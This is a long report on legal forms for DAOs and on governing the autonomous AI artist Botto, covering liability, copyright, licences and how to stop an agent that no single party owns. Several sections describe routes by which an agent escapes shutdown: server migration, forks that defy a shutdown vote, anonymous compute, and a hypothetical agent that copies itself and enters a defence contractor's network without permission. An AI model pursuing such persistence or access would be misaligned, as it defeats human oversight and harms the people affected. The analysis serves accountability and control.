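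The other form is the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024), it needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose, but it does not have to register, appoint officers or keep a list of members. The association is legally separate from its members, who do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it or help to manage it. Someone who sues it must deliver the papers to its agent or an administrator or, if that is impossible, to any member, who does not become liable by receiving them.

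The **Marshall Islands** lets a DAO become either a for-profit or a nonprofit LLC. Its *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* requires the company to give the registrar the name, address, passport number and wallets of anyone with at least 25% of the votes. If nobody has that many, the company must identify whoever actually controls the DAO. Mondaq's *Exploring the Marshall Islands DAO LLC* notes that most members can remain anonymous. But a team that runs a DAO with widely distributed tokens would probably have to identify itself, which would give investigators the information they most need.

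A Cayman foundation company can exist without members or owners. Directors run it, supervisors oversee them, and a licensed local secretary checks incoming assets against money-laundering rules. LlamaRisk's *Institutional Legal Setup for Reinvestment Controller* explains this structure for the DAO of Aave, a crypto lending project. The law firm Conyers (2025) describes the ban on distributing profits to members as the most important part of a foundation's founding document.

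Walkers' *Cayman Islands Foundation Companies* (2024) describes a typical arrangement in which the foundation's directors carry out proposals the DAO has approved. But LlamaRisk notes that directors owe their duties to the foundation, not to token holders. The foundation has a duty to pursue its stated objects only if its constitution expressly creates that duty and names the people who can enforce it in court. Many of the practical rules can be kept in private bylaws, so token holders should read the constitution and ask for the bylaws before assuming that the foundation must obey their votes.

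A foundation may also leave token holders partly exposed to liability. The foundation owes any debt under a contract it signs. But if the DAO still spends money and directs an agent itself, a claimant can argue that its members are still partners in that part of the business. That argument is weaker in the arrangement Walkers describes, where the DAO acts only through the foundation.

In a Swiss foundation, the founder permanently dedicates assets to a purpose, a board manages them, and a public authority usually supervises the board. This protects the purpose but leaves token holders with little formal power. A Swiss association is closer to a DAO because it has voting members. *The Swiss Association as a Legal Wrapper for a Global DAO* (Hostettler and Wojtowicz, 2023) examines the association as a possible form for DAOs that operate worldwide.

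| Form | Who must hold a named role | Who owes its debts | Tax | May it share profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | A registered agent | The company | Members usually owe US tax on their shares | Yes |
| Wyoming DUNA | Nobody | The association | The association may owe US tax | No, but it can pay for services |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | A registered agent and a contact for the DAO | The company | For-profit companies pay tax on gross revenue | Only if it is for-profit |
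| Cayman foundation company | Directors, a secretary and, if it has no members, a supervisor | The foundation | No Cayman income tax | Not with members |
| Swiss foundation | A board | The foundation | Taxable unless exempt | It has no owners to share them with |

The tax column covers only the entity's most obvious tax. A DAO with members or business in several countries may owe tax in those countries too. A nonprofit is not allowed to share out its profits, but it may still owe tax on them.

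### How Uniswap and Nouns became DUNAs

The largest DAO to choose a DUNA is probably Uniswap's, which governs a crypto exchange that runs on smart contracts. The Uniswap Foundation's *Establish Uniswap Governance as “DUNI,” a Wyoming DUNA* (2025) proposed the change in August. The proposal passed an off-chain vote that month, and token holders approved it on the blockchain in September.

The proposal for the new association, DUNI, moved $16.5 million worth of Uniswap's token into a wallet for legal costs and taxes. The Uniswap Foundation expected the tax bill for earlier years, including interest and penalties, to be under $10 million, so much of the cost may have come from back taxes rather than from creating the association. A younger or smaller DAO could pay far less.

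A DUNA does not need officers, but Uniswap appointed some. A Wyoming firm called Cowrie keeps its accounts and prepares its tax returns, and Cowrie's founder, David Kerr, signs them. Kerr also helped write the DUNA law. The Uniswap Foundation deals with lawyers, banks and other suppliers. None of them may set policy, and token holders can vote to end Cowrie's and Kerr's appointments.

During discussion of the proposal, a contributor from the software company ScopeLift asked what would happen if DUNI owed tax and token holders voted against paying it. The association would still owe the money, because a vote would not cancel the debt. But if only a token vote can release money from the treasury, a court order against the association might not be enough to release it. A creditor therefore needs to know who can authorize payments from the treasury as well as which entity owes the debt.

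Nouns DAO is a closer comparison for Botto. It auctions one computer-generated artwork a day, and each work gives its owner a vote. Nouns DAO's *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association (DUNA)* (2025) explains that the winning bid goes to the treasury. The letter dates the DAO's adoption of the DUNA form to early 2024, although the law did not take effect until 1 July that year.

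The bank Mercury refused Nouns DAO an account because it could not verify that the DAO was a DUNA. Nouns asked Wyoming for an optional register, partly for this reason and partly because of lawsuits. Without a public record, a claimant can argue that the association was never legally formed, and members may have to contest that claim before limited liability protects them.

The letter also asked Wyoming to let DUNAs use AI agents in administration and governance, provided that human members could overrule them. The amendments in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), effective 1 July 2026, include neither of the requested changes. An administrator must still be a "person", which the law defines as an individual or an organisation, so a DUNA cannot appoint an AI agent to the role. It can, however, use algorithms to help make decisions.

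### Could Botto become a DUNA?

No public evidence shows that BottoDAO has a legal wrapper. In 2023 the member who asked for a constitution also asked for "some legal wrapper", which suggests that the DAO had none then. The plan that BottoDAO's leaders published for 2024–25 covers hiring, the treasury and licences but doesn't mention a legal entity. One may still exist, because a DUNA need not register and a foundation might operate without publicity. The team could settle the matter by publishing the name and founding documents of whatever entity signs its contracts.

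BottoDAO could probably find the 100 members it would need to become a DUNA. Hudson estimates that only 100 to 200 people usually vote on images, but the law counts anyone with the right to help choose administrators or develop policy, so holders who stake tokens but rarely vote would count too. However, 100 wallets may belong to fewer than 100 people.

Selling art would not disqualify Botto either. A DUNA may make a profit if it spends the money on its nonprofit purpose, which for Botto could be the development of an autonomous artist. But Botto pays 40% of its auction revenue to voters, and Wyoming law prohibits a DUNA from distributing "any part of its income or profits" to members. Because the ban covers income as well as profits, taking the 40% out of revenue before expenses does not avoid it.

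However, the law lets a DUNA pay reasonable compensation for services, expressly including voting, and the 2026 amendments kept this exception. Botto has a serious argument that its payments to voters qualify, because voters train the software and people who don't vote receive nothing.

The way Botto divides the money weakens that argument. Suppose a work sells for 10 ETH, so that voters share the value of 4 ETH, and they have spent a million Voting Points between them. Three people each spend ten minutes comparing images:

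- One has no tokens and spends 100 free points. They receive nothing.
- One has 100 staked tokens and spends 200 points. They receive the value of 0.0008 ETH.
- One has 199,900 staked tokens and spends 200,000 points. They receive the value of 0.8 ETH.

All three did the same work. The third person's extra points probably had little effect on Botto's training, because it discounts large holdings. A court could reasonably conclude that the third person earned a return on their tokens rather than a wage.

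As it stands, the 40% share probably breaks the rule against distributions. This is a judgement based on the wording of the law, because there seems to be no court ruling on what counts as reasonable pay for voting. If Botto ignored the problem, a claimant could argue that it was a business for profit and that its members were partners after all. A DUNA's rules also cannot shield administrators from liability to the association for improper distributions.

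BottoDAO could instead pay a fixed amount for each completed voting session, regardless of the voter's stake or the work's sale price. That would look much more like a wage, but it would reward anyone who opened many accounts, so Botto would need a way to check that voters were separate people. The 10% of revenue that now rewards useful comments and other contributions fits the exception better, if the DAO can explain how it scores them. Or Botto could follow Nouns and put all the proceeds into the treasury. The law also lets a DUNA buy back membership interests if its rules allow this, which might benefit holders without paying them a dividend.

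A Wyoming DAO LLC or a for-profit Marshall Islands company could keep the 40% share. But a token that entitles its holder to income looks more like a security, which was the main complaint in the Lido case. The Marshall Islands exempts governance tokens from its own securities law only if they carry no economic rights or come from a nonprofit. Botto may therefore have to choose between rewarding large holders and getting a nonprofit's legal protection.

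### Who bears a $600,000 loss?

Suppose an agent causes $600,000 of harm and its DAO is legally responsible. The treasury holds $150,000, and no individual did anything wrong. After the victim collects the whole treasury, $450,000 remains unpaid.

If the DAO has no legal wrapper and a court treats it as a partnership, the victim can sue the partners for the $450,000. If every partner is anonymous or unable to pay, she bears the loss.

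If the DAO is an LLC or a DUNA, its members owe nothing and the victim bears the $450,000. Insurance could reduce that sum. If the entity has a policy that covers the harm and pays up to $250,000, she still loses $200,000. Leaving legal costs aside, the possible outcomes are:

| Arrangement | Treasury pays | Members pay | Insurer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No wrapper, wealthy partner found | $150,000 | $450,000 | $0 | $0 |
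| No wrapper, no partner who can pay | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Wrapper without insurance | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Wrapper with $250,000 of cover | $150,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $200,000 |

A wrapper therefore protects members but can leave the victim without full compensation. How much she loses depends on whether, without the wrapper, she could have found a partner able to pay. If the DAO's holders are anonymous, she might do better with a wrapper, because she could sue a named entity and would not have to prove that a partnership existed.

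The treasury may not hold $150,000 by the time she wins. If most of it is in the DAO's own token, news of the harm could lower the token's price. A DUNA may also reimburse members and administrators for liabilities they incur on its behalf, and it can advance their legal costs if members without a stake in the case approve. Both payments come from the treasury she is trying to collect from. She has some protection if the members close the association, because under Wyoming law they must pay its debts before they share out what is left.

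Wyoming's law expressly lets a DUNA buy insurance for claims against its members and administrators. Such a policy may pay nothing if the victim wins only against the DUNA itself, so the DUNA needs its own liability cover. The law does not require it to have insurance or a minimum reserve. Policies may also exclude the agent's acts, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies.

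Uniswap's $16.5 million fund is for lawyers and taxes, and the proposal sets aside no money for people the DAO might harm. A DAO that runs an AI agent could do better by estimating the largest loss the agent might plausibly cause and keeping enough insurance and stable assets to pay for it. In the example, $450,000 of suitable cover would have paid the victim in full without exposing any member to the loss.

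### What an entity can own and sign

A wrapper also helps a DAO with ordinary business. LlamaRisk lists things that a bare DAO cannot do, including signing contracts, holding legal title to assets and passing banks' identity checks. The court in the Ooki case imposed a penalty on a bare DAO, so LlamaRisk goes too far in adding that a DAO cannot bear liability in a conventional sense.

Botto has exhibited widely, including a solo show at the auction house Sotheby's in 2024. A gallery planning such a show needs somebody to promise that it may reproduce the images, agree who pays if a screen breaks, and receive the money. If the DAO has no legal entity, a member of the team can sign, but that person may be held to the agreement personally if the DAO breaks it. A supplier can also sign, as ElevenYellow did with Botto's hosting companies, but the DAO then depends on that supplier. A legal entity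 can authorise an officer to sign for it, and the contract continues if the officer leaves.

A DAO without a legal form may also be unable to own its agent's software. An independent programmer generally owns the copyright in their code unless they transfer it in writing, and a transfer to "BottoDAO" may fail if BottoDAO is not a legal entity. A legal entity could own Botto's code, name, website address and trained taste model. Such ownership would have mattered to the holders of ai16z's token, who were left with little when Shaw Walters kept the software.

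Aave is trying to separate ownership of its intellectual property from its founding company. *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property* (Jones, 2026), which its publisher labels as having had no human review, describes a plan for a foundation without members to hold that property. But separate votes would decide whether to transfer the trademark, the website addresses and the code. The foundation would not control Aave's smart contracts. In October 2026 this was still a proposal.

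### Who owns the copyright in Botto's art?

Botto's guidelines include a preference for image models whose terms allow BottoDAO to hold "full copyright" in the images they produce, but those images may not be copyrightable under American law.

The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that the author of a work must be human. Thaler argued that he owned the image as an employer owns an employee's work, but the court replied that a human must have made that kind of work too. BottoDAO therefore could not obtain copyright by calling Botto its employee. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

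The judges did not decide whether Thaler himself could be the author, because he had not properly raised that argument. Members of BottoDAO might make a similar argument, since thousands of people have shaped Botto's style. This would be difficult, because the Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control over an image to be its author. A person can still own what they contribute, such as creative changes to an image or the arrangement of several images in a book.

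Botto's voters contribute less to each image than someone who writes a prompt, because they see only the finished pictures. By Botto's own account, its developers added a small number of chosen prompts at the start. Since January 2025 it has also made some images by "remixing", which means giving an image model a randomly chosen earlier image along with a random prompt. Neither gives anyone much of a claim to a particular work. Botto's rule against human interference supports its reputation as an autonomous artist, but it also removes the human contribution that copyright requires.

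Voters might have a better claim to a collection. They picked 25 Discards out of 520, and an original selection can have its own copyright. That right would protect the choice and arrangement of the 25 but not the individual images. Its owner would be hard to identify because the choice was made by many votes.

Other countries may decide differently. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements needed to create a computer-generated work as its author, although the government has considered abolishing the rule. For Botto's works, that person might be Klingemann, the core team or, less plausibly, the voters. If BottoDAO had a legal entity, these people could transfer to it any rights they turned out to have.

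Without copyright, other people could print and sell a Botto image in the United States without paying the DAO. The NFT's buyer would still own it, and its scarcity does not depend on copyright. BottoDAO could protect itself in part by contract, for example by requiring a gallery not to sell prints without permission, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A trademark could also stop strangers from selling their own pictures as Botto's, if the DAO had a legal entity to register it.

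### Model licences

A model's licence cannot create copyright that the law doesn't recognise. When its terms give users full rights in the images, the developer is promising not to claim those rights. Without that promise, BottoDAO might need the developer's permission to sell Botto's work. Yet the preference for such terms is only a guideline, and BIP-55 does not require Klingemann to follow it when he adds a model without a vote. It does rule out restrictive commercial licences, which would exclude many of the worst cases.

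Licences can also limit how people use a model. For example, new commercial terms delayed work on Botto's art engine. After many developers changed their terms to suit artists better, BottoDAO added Flux 1.1 for its Synthetic Histories period.

BottoDAO's leaders did not name the licences that had caused the trouble, but the licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium illustrates the problem. When Stability AI released this model in June 2024, small businesses had to pay $20 a month to use it commercially and could make no more than 6,000 images a month. Botto can make more than ten times as many in a week. Stability AI dropped that limit in July but still required any business with more than $1 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement.

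Botto reported sales of $1.84 million in 2025, so it would probably need such an agreement for that model. If Klingemann signed it in his own name, the licence might not cover the DAO's sales and might end if he left. A legal entity could hold the licence itself and keep it when the DAO appointed a new Guardian.

A legal entity would also give the model's developer somebody to sue if Botto broke the licence terms, for example by publishing prohibited images. BottoDAO's leaders may have had this in mind when they warned of censorship, since a DAO that could lose its licence has a reason to filter Botto's images. The DAO could avoid some of these conditions by using models with permissive open-source licences, but it would then have to do without any better models that weren't available under such licences.

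## How to stop an agent that no single party owns

Losing a model licence would not stop Botto, because it could keep running on older models. Several people could halt it within minutes, but none of them could guarantee that it stayed off, and nobody could fully undo what it had already published.

### Eight places to intervene

| Stopping point | Who can act | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
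| Governance vote | Token holders | About twelve days at Botto | Everything, until somebody carries out the result |
| Code maintainer | Klingemann, and perhaps others with access | Minutes | The money, and any copies of the code |
| Server host | The vendor or the hosting company | Minutes | Backups that somebody can run elsewhere |
| Model provider | The company behind a rented model | Minutes | Open models that people have downloaded |
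| Signing keys | Enough treasury signers to block a payment | At once, by refusing to sign | The software, until unpaid bills stop it |
| Funding | Buyers and patrons | Months or years | The agent's savings |
| Sales platform | SuperRare | Probably hours | The NFT, which other marketplaces can show |
| Court order | A judge, if there is somebody to order | Days to years | Whatever lies outside the court's reach |

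The people who control the machines an agent runs on can stop it fastest, but the effect may not last. Hu and Rong point out that an agent on an ordinary cloud service can move to a market where anyone can rent out computing power. Some capable models now run on a desktop computer such as a Mac Mini, where no hosting company would see them.

Cutting off Botto's income would be the slowest method. Its treasury held about 610 ETH in October 2025. At the early November 2026 price of roughly $2,250 per ETH, that would cover a team budget of $45,000 a month for two and a half years without any sales.

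Stopping one part can leave the others running. If SuperRare refused to list Botto's work, the software could still make images and mint them through Manifold, a separate service. Anyone who wants to stop an agent quickly should therefore approach the maintainer, the host and the marketplace at the same time.

### How long it would take to stop Botto

Suppose the false accusation against Clara goes online on a Wednesday morning. A token holder immediately proposes halting Botto until somebody finds out what went wrong, and every stage takes as long as the rules allow.

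| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0, Wednesday | Bidding on the portrait opens. Klingemann or the host could halt Botto now. |
| 2, Friday | The auction closes. Moderators finish their review and the forum debate begins. |
| 6, Tuesday | The next voting round closes, and the software titles and describes another winner. |
| 7–9, Wednesday to Friday | That work goes to auction. |
| 9, Friday | The debate ends and the 72-hour Snapshot vote opens. |
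| 12, Monday | The vote closes, and somebody has to carry out the result. |
| 13, Tuesday | Another round closes. |

By the time the vote closed, Botto would have sold the portrait and offered another work, and it could have generated 120,000 more images. Switching it off would then be quick, but building a missing safeguard might take weeks. For comparison, the vote on BIP-100, the scheme for lending Voting Points, ended on 11 June 2026, and MannyBotto estimated that the scheme's first phase alone would take an engineer about 20 working days.

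Klingemann could pause Botto without the delay, but Botto's page on its art engine doesn't explicitly give him that power. He would be relying on his access to the code rather than on authority from the DAO, and he would have to guess whether members would approve afterwards.

OpenAI has a faster system, called Control Room, for its own research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It connects to every research job in which a model generates output, and if it fails, the output stops. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, also describes sandboxes, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous behaviour.

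The 35 seconds exclude the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. Klingemann might switch off Botto's software almost as quickly once he decided to. The important difference is that one company runs OpenAI's research machines and can authorise its staff to stop them, whereas Botto's DAO needs twelve days to make an official decision.

### Emergency powers

Some DAOs let a small group act before a vote. The simplest tool is a *pause function*, a switch that a smart contract checks before doing anything important. Whoever holds a particular key can flip the switch. Developers have to build it in beforehand, and it affects only that contract. Pausing the contract that sells Botto's works, for example, would not stop the servers from making more images.

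A *security council* is a small group whose keys can do more, sometimes including replacing the DAO's software. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, has a council of twelve members, nine of whom must sign. The council used its powers in April 2026 after thieves took about $292 million from the crypto project Kelp DAO. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that some of the stolen ETH had moved to an Arbitrum wallet whose key only the thieves had.

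Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved the money without that key:

1. It upgraded a contract on Ethereum that passes transactions to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender.
2. It used the function to send a transaction as if it came from the thieves' wallet. This moved the ETH to an address from which only a further DAO decision could release it.
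3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps took place in one transaction, so if any step had failed, none would have taken effect. The council froze 30,766 ETH, roughly a quarter of what the thieves had taken. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) values the frozen ETH at about $71.1 million. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April, two days after the theft. Law enforcement had given the council information about the thieves' identity.

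Token holders then voted on whether to release the ETH to a fund for the victims. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports 90.96% support in a preliminary vote. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* says the binding vote and its waiting periods would take another 35 days. It is sensible for an emergency power to freeze funds faster than they can be released, because a mistaken freeze is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken payment.

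Even a council can be slow. Arbitrum's Security Council took about 66 hours to fix a flaw in the DAO's own governance contracts, nearly as long as a Snapshot vote at Botto (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). It fixed another software flaw about two hours after the foundation alerted it (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025).

In October 2026 the council used the impersonation method again, the day after a theft from the exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, reports that the council froze 8,425 ETH and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens.

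### The case against a council

Many Arbitrum members welcomed the April freeze but worried about the power that made it possible. Robby Greenfield, replying to the foundation's announcement, called the freeze the right decision but noted that nothing limited the impersonation function to stolen money, and that nine people could use it on anyone. Other members asked for published rules on when the council may act, who may ask it to, and what it must disclose afterwards. Greenfield also pointed to the opposite problem at Aave, a lending project whose governance was too slow to change its risk settings during the same crisis, with about $8 billion exposed.

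A council also gives thieves a target. Travers Smith reports that attackers posed as a trading firm to win the trust of contributors to Drift, a crypto exchange, meeting them at conferences and depositing more than $1 million of their own money. They eventually obtained from Drift's security council pre-signed approvals that gave them administrative control. On 1 April 2026 they took about $285 million in twelve minutes. Drift had no compulsory delay between approving a change and carrying it out, so nobody had time to object.

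A DAO that can freeze money can also be drawn into court over it. North Korean hackers were suspected of the Kelp theft, and victims of North Korean terrorism held unpaid court judgments against the country. On 1 May, the victims' lawyers served "Arbitrum DAO" with a notice forbidding it to move the frozen ETH. Charlie Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a post on the DAO's forum, warned that disobeying the notice was punishable as contempt of court.

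Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) describes what followed. Its American company, Aave LLC, challenged the notice on 4 May, and the court held a hearing two days later. On 8 May the judge allowed the DAO to vote on transferring the ETH to Aave LLC, which would have to obey the same restraint. She ruled that voting would not violate the notice, but did not decide who would finally get the ETH.

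If nobody had been able to freeze the ETH, the creditors would have had little reason to serve the DAO with legal papers. The ability to freeze assets is a disadvantage for token holders but helps people with claims against a DAO.

For Botto, the objection that a council would bring back central control is fairly weak, because Klingemann, the host and the treasury's signers can already stop important parts of the project. The DAO has not clearly said when they should. A narrow, written power would make these people easier to hold to account. The DAO could let a small council pause publication and sales, but not spend money, change the code or vote on anyone's behalf. The council would have to publish its reasons, and its members should not all come from the core team.

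A pause should expire unless token holders renew it, so that the council cannot close Botto by default. But it must last long enough for the DAO to decide. A seven-day pause would end five days before an ordinary vote closed, so the DAO would need either a pause of about three weeks or a faster emergency procedure. The pause should apply to publication, which causes the harm that is hardest to reverse. The software could keep making images as long as nobody outside the project saw them.

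### Why success makes Botto harder to stop

BottoDAO envisions Botto as a "fully autonomous and immortal artist". Hudson told Meier that the team wants Botto's original system to "persist long beyond us", and that the team has learned to automate more of the supporting systems and depend less on particular people. Each successful step would leave fewer people able to stop the agent.

Relying less on Klingemann and on a single host would protect Botto against accidents, but it would also make Botto harder to shut down deliberately. If Botto's software automatically moved to a new server whenever the old one failed, it would also move when a host switched it off on purpose.

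Forking would be a bigger obstacle to stopping Botto. BottoDAO is still discussing whether to make "the entire protocol forkable". If it did, anyone could rent some computers and start again with a new token. A minority who disagreed with a vote to shut Botto down could then keep a copy running, and the vote would not bind them.

Such a copy need not be expensive, because it could make far fewer images than Botto does now. It would still need a trained taste model and would lack Botto's treasury and Klingemann's reputation, so collectors might ignore it. Or they might pay more for its work because the DAO had tried to stop it.

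A fork can also protect members. If a large holder took over BottoDAO, or the host refused to obey the DAO, members could leave and continue the project elsewhere. The option to fork therefore makes Botto harder to take over, but also harder to stop. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for an AI that makes pictures, but it would be much harder to defend for an agent that can break into computers.

BottoDAO could get some of the benefits of openness without giving up control completely. For instance, it could publish the code for inspection but keep the trained taste model and Botto's memory with a custodian, who would release them if the team disappeared. Outsiders could then check how Botto worked but would have to train their own taste model to run it. The DAO should decide what to withhold before it publishes anything, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

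Even training may become hard to stop. Hu and Rong describe INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers coordinated training across computers that anyone could contribute. They cite a researcher, Long, who uses the term "No-Off Problem" for the inability of any one party to halt a collectively trained model.

### What courts can do about immutable code

Courts and governments have already tried to stop software that nobody can change. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, accusing it of helping to launder more than $7 billion. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it, including the addresses of its smart contracts. GitHub removed its code, and Circle, which issues a dollar-pegged token, froze the tokens in those contracts.

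Six users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest, so the case depended on whether the contracts were property. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the immutable contracts were not property. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a 2020 procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change them. The court reasoned that nobody could own these contracts because nobody could exclude others from using them.

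The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling did not protect contracts that somebody could still alter, prevent Congress from changing the law, or shield developers from prosecution. Two co-founders were convicted, but neither conviction changed the contracts. A Dutch court had sentenced Alexey Pertsev to prison before the sanctions were lifted, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

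The sanctions on Tornado Cash reduced its business while they lasted, because intermediaries obeyed them. An AI agent would probably be more vulnerable to such pressure, since it needs hosts and customers as well as code. If it keeps its funds in a dollar-pegged token, the issuer may be able to freeze them even if nobody else can obtain the agent's key.

If someone still has control, a court can order them to use it. In 2022, thieves took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and put some of the proceeds into the crypto application Oasis. According to Travers Smith, the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to recover the assets without the thieves' key, through a flaw in the company's own software. The court could order this even though the company had apparently not planned to have that power.

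Courts can also order people not to move or spend stolen money. After the theft in October 2026, Binance obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. An exchange can obey by refusing to cash out the funds, but the order alone cannot stop a thief from moving them between private wallets.

As a last resort, the people who run a blockchain can change its record of past transactions. After an attacker took about 3.6 million ETH from TheDAO in 2016, most of Ethereum's participants adopted a version of the record that returned it. Those who refused kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. Such agreement is rare, and a court would struggle to impose it on thousands of people in different countries. However, in *Tulip Trading v Van der Laan* (2023), the English Court of Appeal found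 it arguable that Bitcoin's developers owed duties to people who had lost access to their coins, though the answer would depend on how much control the developers actually had.

But Hu and Rong's comparison between Tornado Cash and AI agents is inexact. Thousands of computers run Tornado Cash's contracts as part of running Ethereum, so it needs no server of its own. Large AI models need far too much computing power to run that way. Even an agent in sealed hardware runs on a machine that somebody can unplug, although a court may be unable to find every such machine.

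Botto is even easier to reach. Its records on the blockchain are permanent, but its art engine runs on ordinary servers and its maintainer is well known. Today, a court could order Klingemann, the team or the host to stop it. Such an order might no longer work if the DAO achieved the immortality it wants.

### What happens to the money and the art

If Botto were switched off, collectors would keep the NFTs it had sold them, and the accusation against Clara would stay on the blockchain. The images are on IPFS, where a file remains available only while at least one computer stores a copy. A DAO that is closing should therefore pay for storage or ask a museum to keep copies. Otherwise, collectors could end up owning NFTs that point to missing pictures.

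Token holders could vote on who should receive the treasury's money, but three of the six key holders would have to sign the payments. Abracadabra's closure, decided by two voters, shows why a DAO should settle the rules early, while nobody knows who would gain from them.

BottoDAO should pay its creditors before distributing anything to its members. If it were a California partnership, the law would require this, and closing would not release the partners from old debts. Suppose the treasury holds 600 ETH, the DAO owes suppliers 50 ETH, and Clara is suing for the equivalent of 150 ETH. The DAO could pay the suppliers, hold back 150 ETH until the case ends, and distribute the other 400 ETH.

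The DAO would then have to decide which tokens qualify for a share. There were 93.9 million $BOTTO in November 2024, of which the treasury held 15.5 million. If the DAO divided 400 ETH among all of them, a person with a million tokens would get about 4.3 ETH, and part of the money would go back to the treasury. Leaving out the treasury's tokens would raise that person's share to about 5.1 ETH.

Royalties could also keep arriving for years as collectors resold Botto's work. Somebody would have to keep the keys to the receiving wallet and know who was entitled to the income. A legal entity could do this under written instructions. Without an entity, the former signers would be holding money for a group that had officially ceased to exist.

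An orderly shutdown could follow these steps:

1. Stop publication and sales, and announce who made the decision.
2. Copy the logs, the voting data and the taste model to a custodian, in case a court or investigator needs them.
3. Shut down the servers, cancel the agent's access to rented models and social media, and replace any keys it could use.
4. Pay creditors and set aside money for claims that are still open.
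5. Distribute what is left, and decide who owns the name, the code, the memory and the millions of images that voters never saw.

Deleting the taste model too early could destroy the evidence Clara needs to show why the software selected her portrait. Keeping it indefinitely would make Botto easy to restart, and selling it could give control of Botto to a buyer whom no token holder had chosen. The DAO could ask the custodian to keep the model offline until the claims were settled, and then to follow the token holders' decision about deleting it.

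## Proposals for agents with no identifiable principal

A court could order Klingemann or Botto's host to switch Botto off because their identities are public. Suppose that BottoDAO published its software and strangers launched a copy called Magpie. Magpie's developers and token holders use wallets that nobody can link to their names, and they pay for its servers in cryptocurrency. If Magpie published the false accusation against Clara, she would not know whom to sue.

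*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can attribute an AI agent's conduct to identifiable human principals without treating the AI as a person. This approach could help Clara against Botto, but not against Magpie. Other researchers propose barring agents from operating without a named person behind them, or requiring such agents to hold money that victims can claim.

### Attaching a name to an agent

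*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* connects each AI action to a human principal. *Thick identity* separates one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did wrong.

In one hypothetical, someone asks an AI to speed up their home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell who was behind the one that approved the connection.

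The Agent Name Service (ANS) tries to provide part of thin identity. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched it as a project on 10 November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft from April, describe how it works:

1. An operator gives the agent an address on an internet domain and applies to a registration authority.
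2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain, for example by asking them to add a particular record to its settings.
3. The authority issues a certificate for that version of the agent. Any change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new certificate.
4. A public log records the registration, and nobody can later alter or remove the entry.
5. Anyone about to deal with the agent can check its certificate and the log.

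This proves that whoever is behind an agent controls a domain, but it may not identify them, because naming the person or organisation is optional. In the draft's example, a payment agent about to send $50,000 to a supplier must detect an impostor with a similar web address. But the impostor could register that address with ANS too, so the payer would still need to know the supplier's real address or insist on a verified organisation.

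Registration also doesn't show whether an agent behaves well. The draft leaves checking to whoever deals with the agent, and Magpie's collectors might not do it. If Magpie had registered, Clara could see from the log which version was current when Magpie accused her, and the company that sold the domain might have a customer's name. The log would be less useful if Magpie learned from votes as Botto does. Unless its developers registered a new version whenever they retrained the taste model, the log would show no change while the agent's behaviour shifted.

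A stricter scheme would keep Magpie from operating. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes keeping an agent dormant unless its chain of control ends in a natural person or an accountable fiduciary, such as a trustee. Only an unchangeable program could run without a means of halting it, because people could estimate its potential harm in advance and set money aside. An agent that sets its own goals would need live control or a live means of recovery.

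Magpie's token holders could perhaps satisfy this rule by hiring a trustee, while keeping their own names secret. That would be enough for Clara if the trustee had the power to stop Magpie and the money to pay her. But the rule would work only where a host, bank or marketplace applied it.

### A company that people own and AIs run

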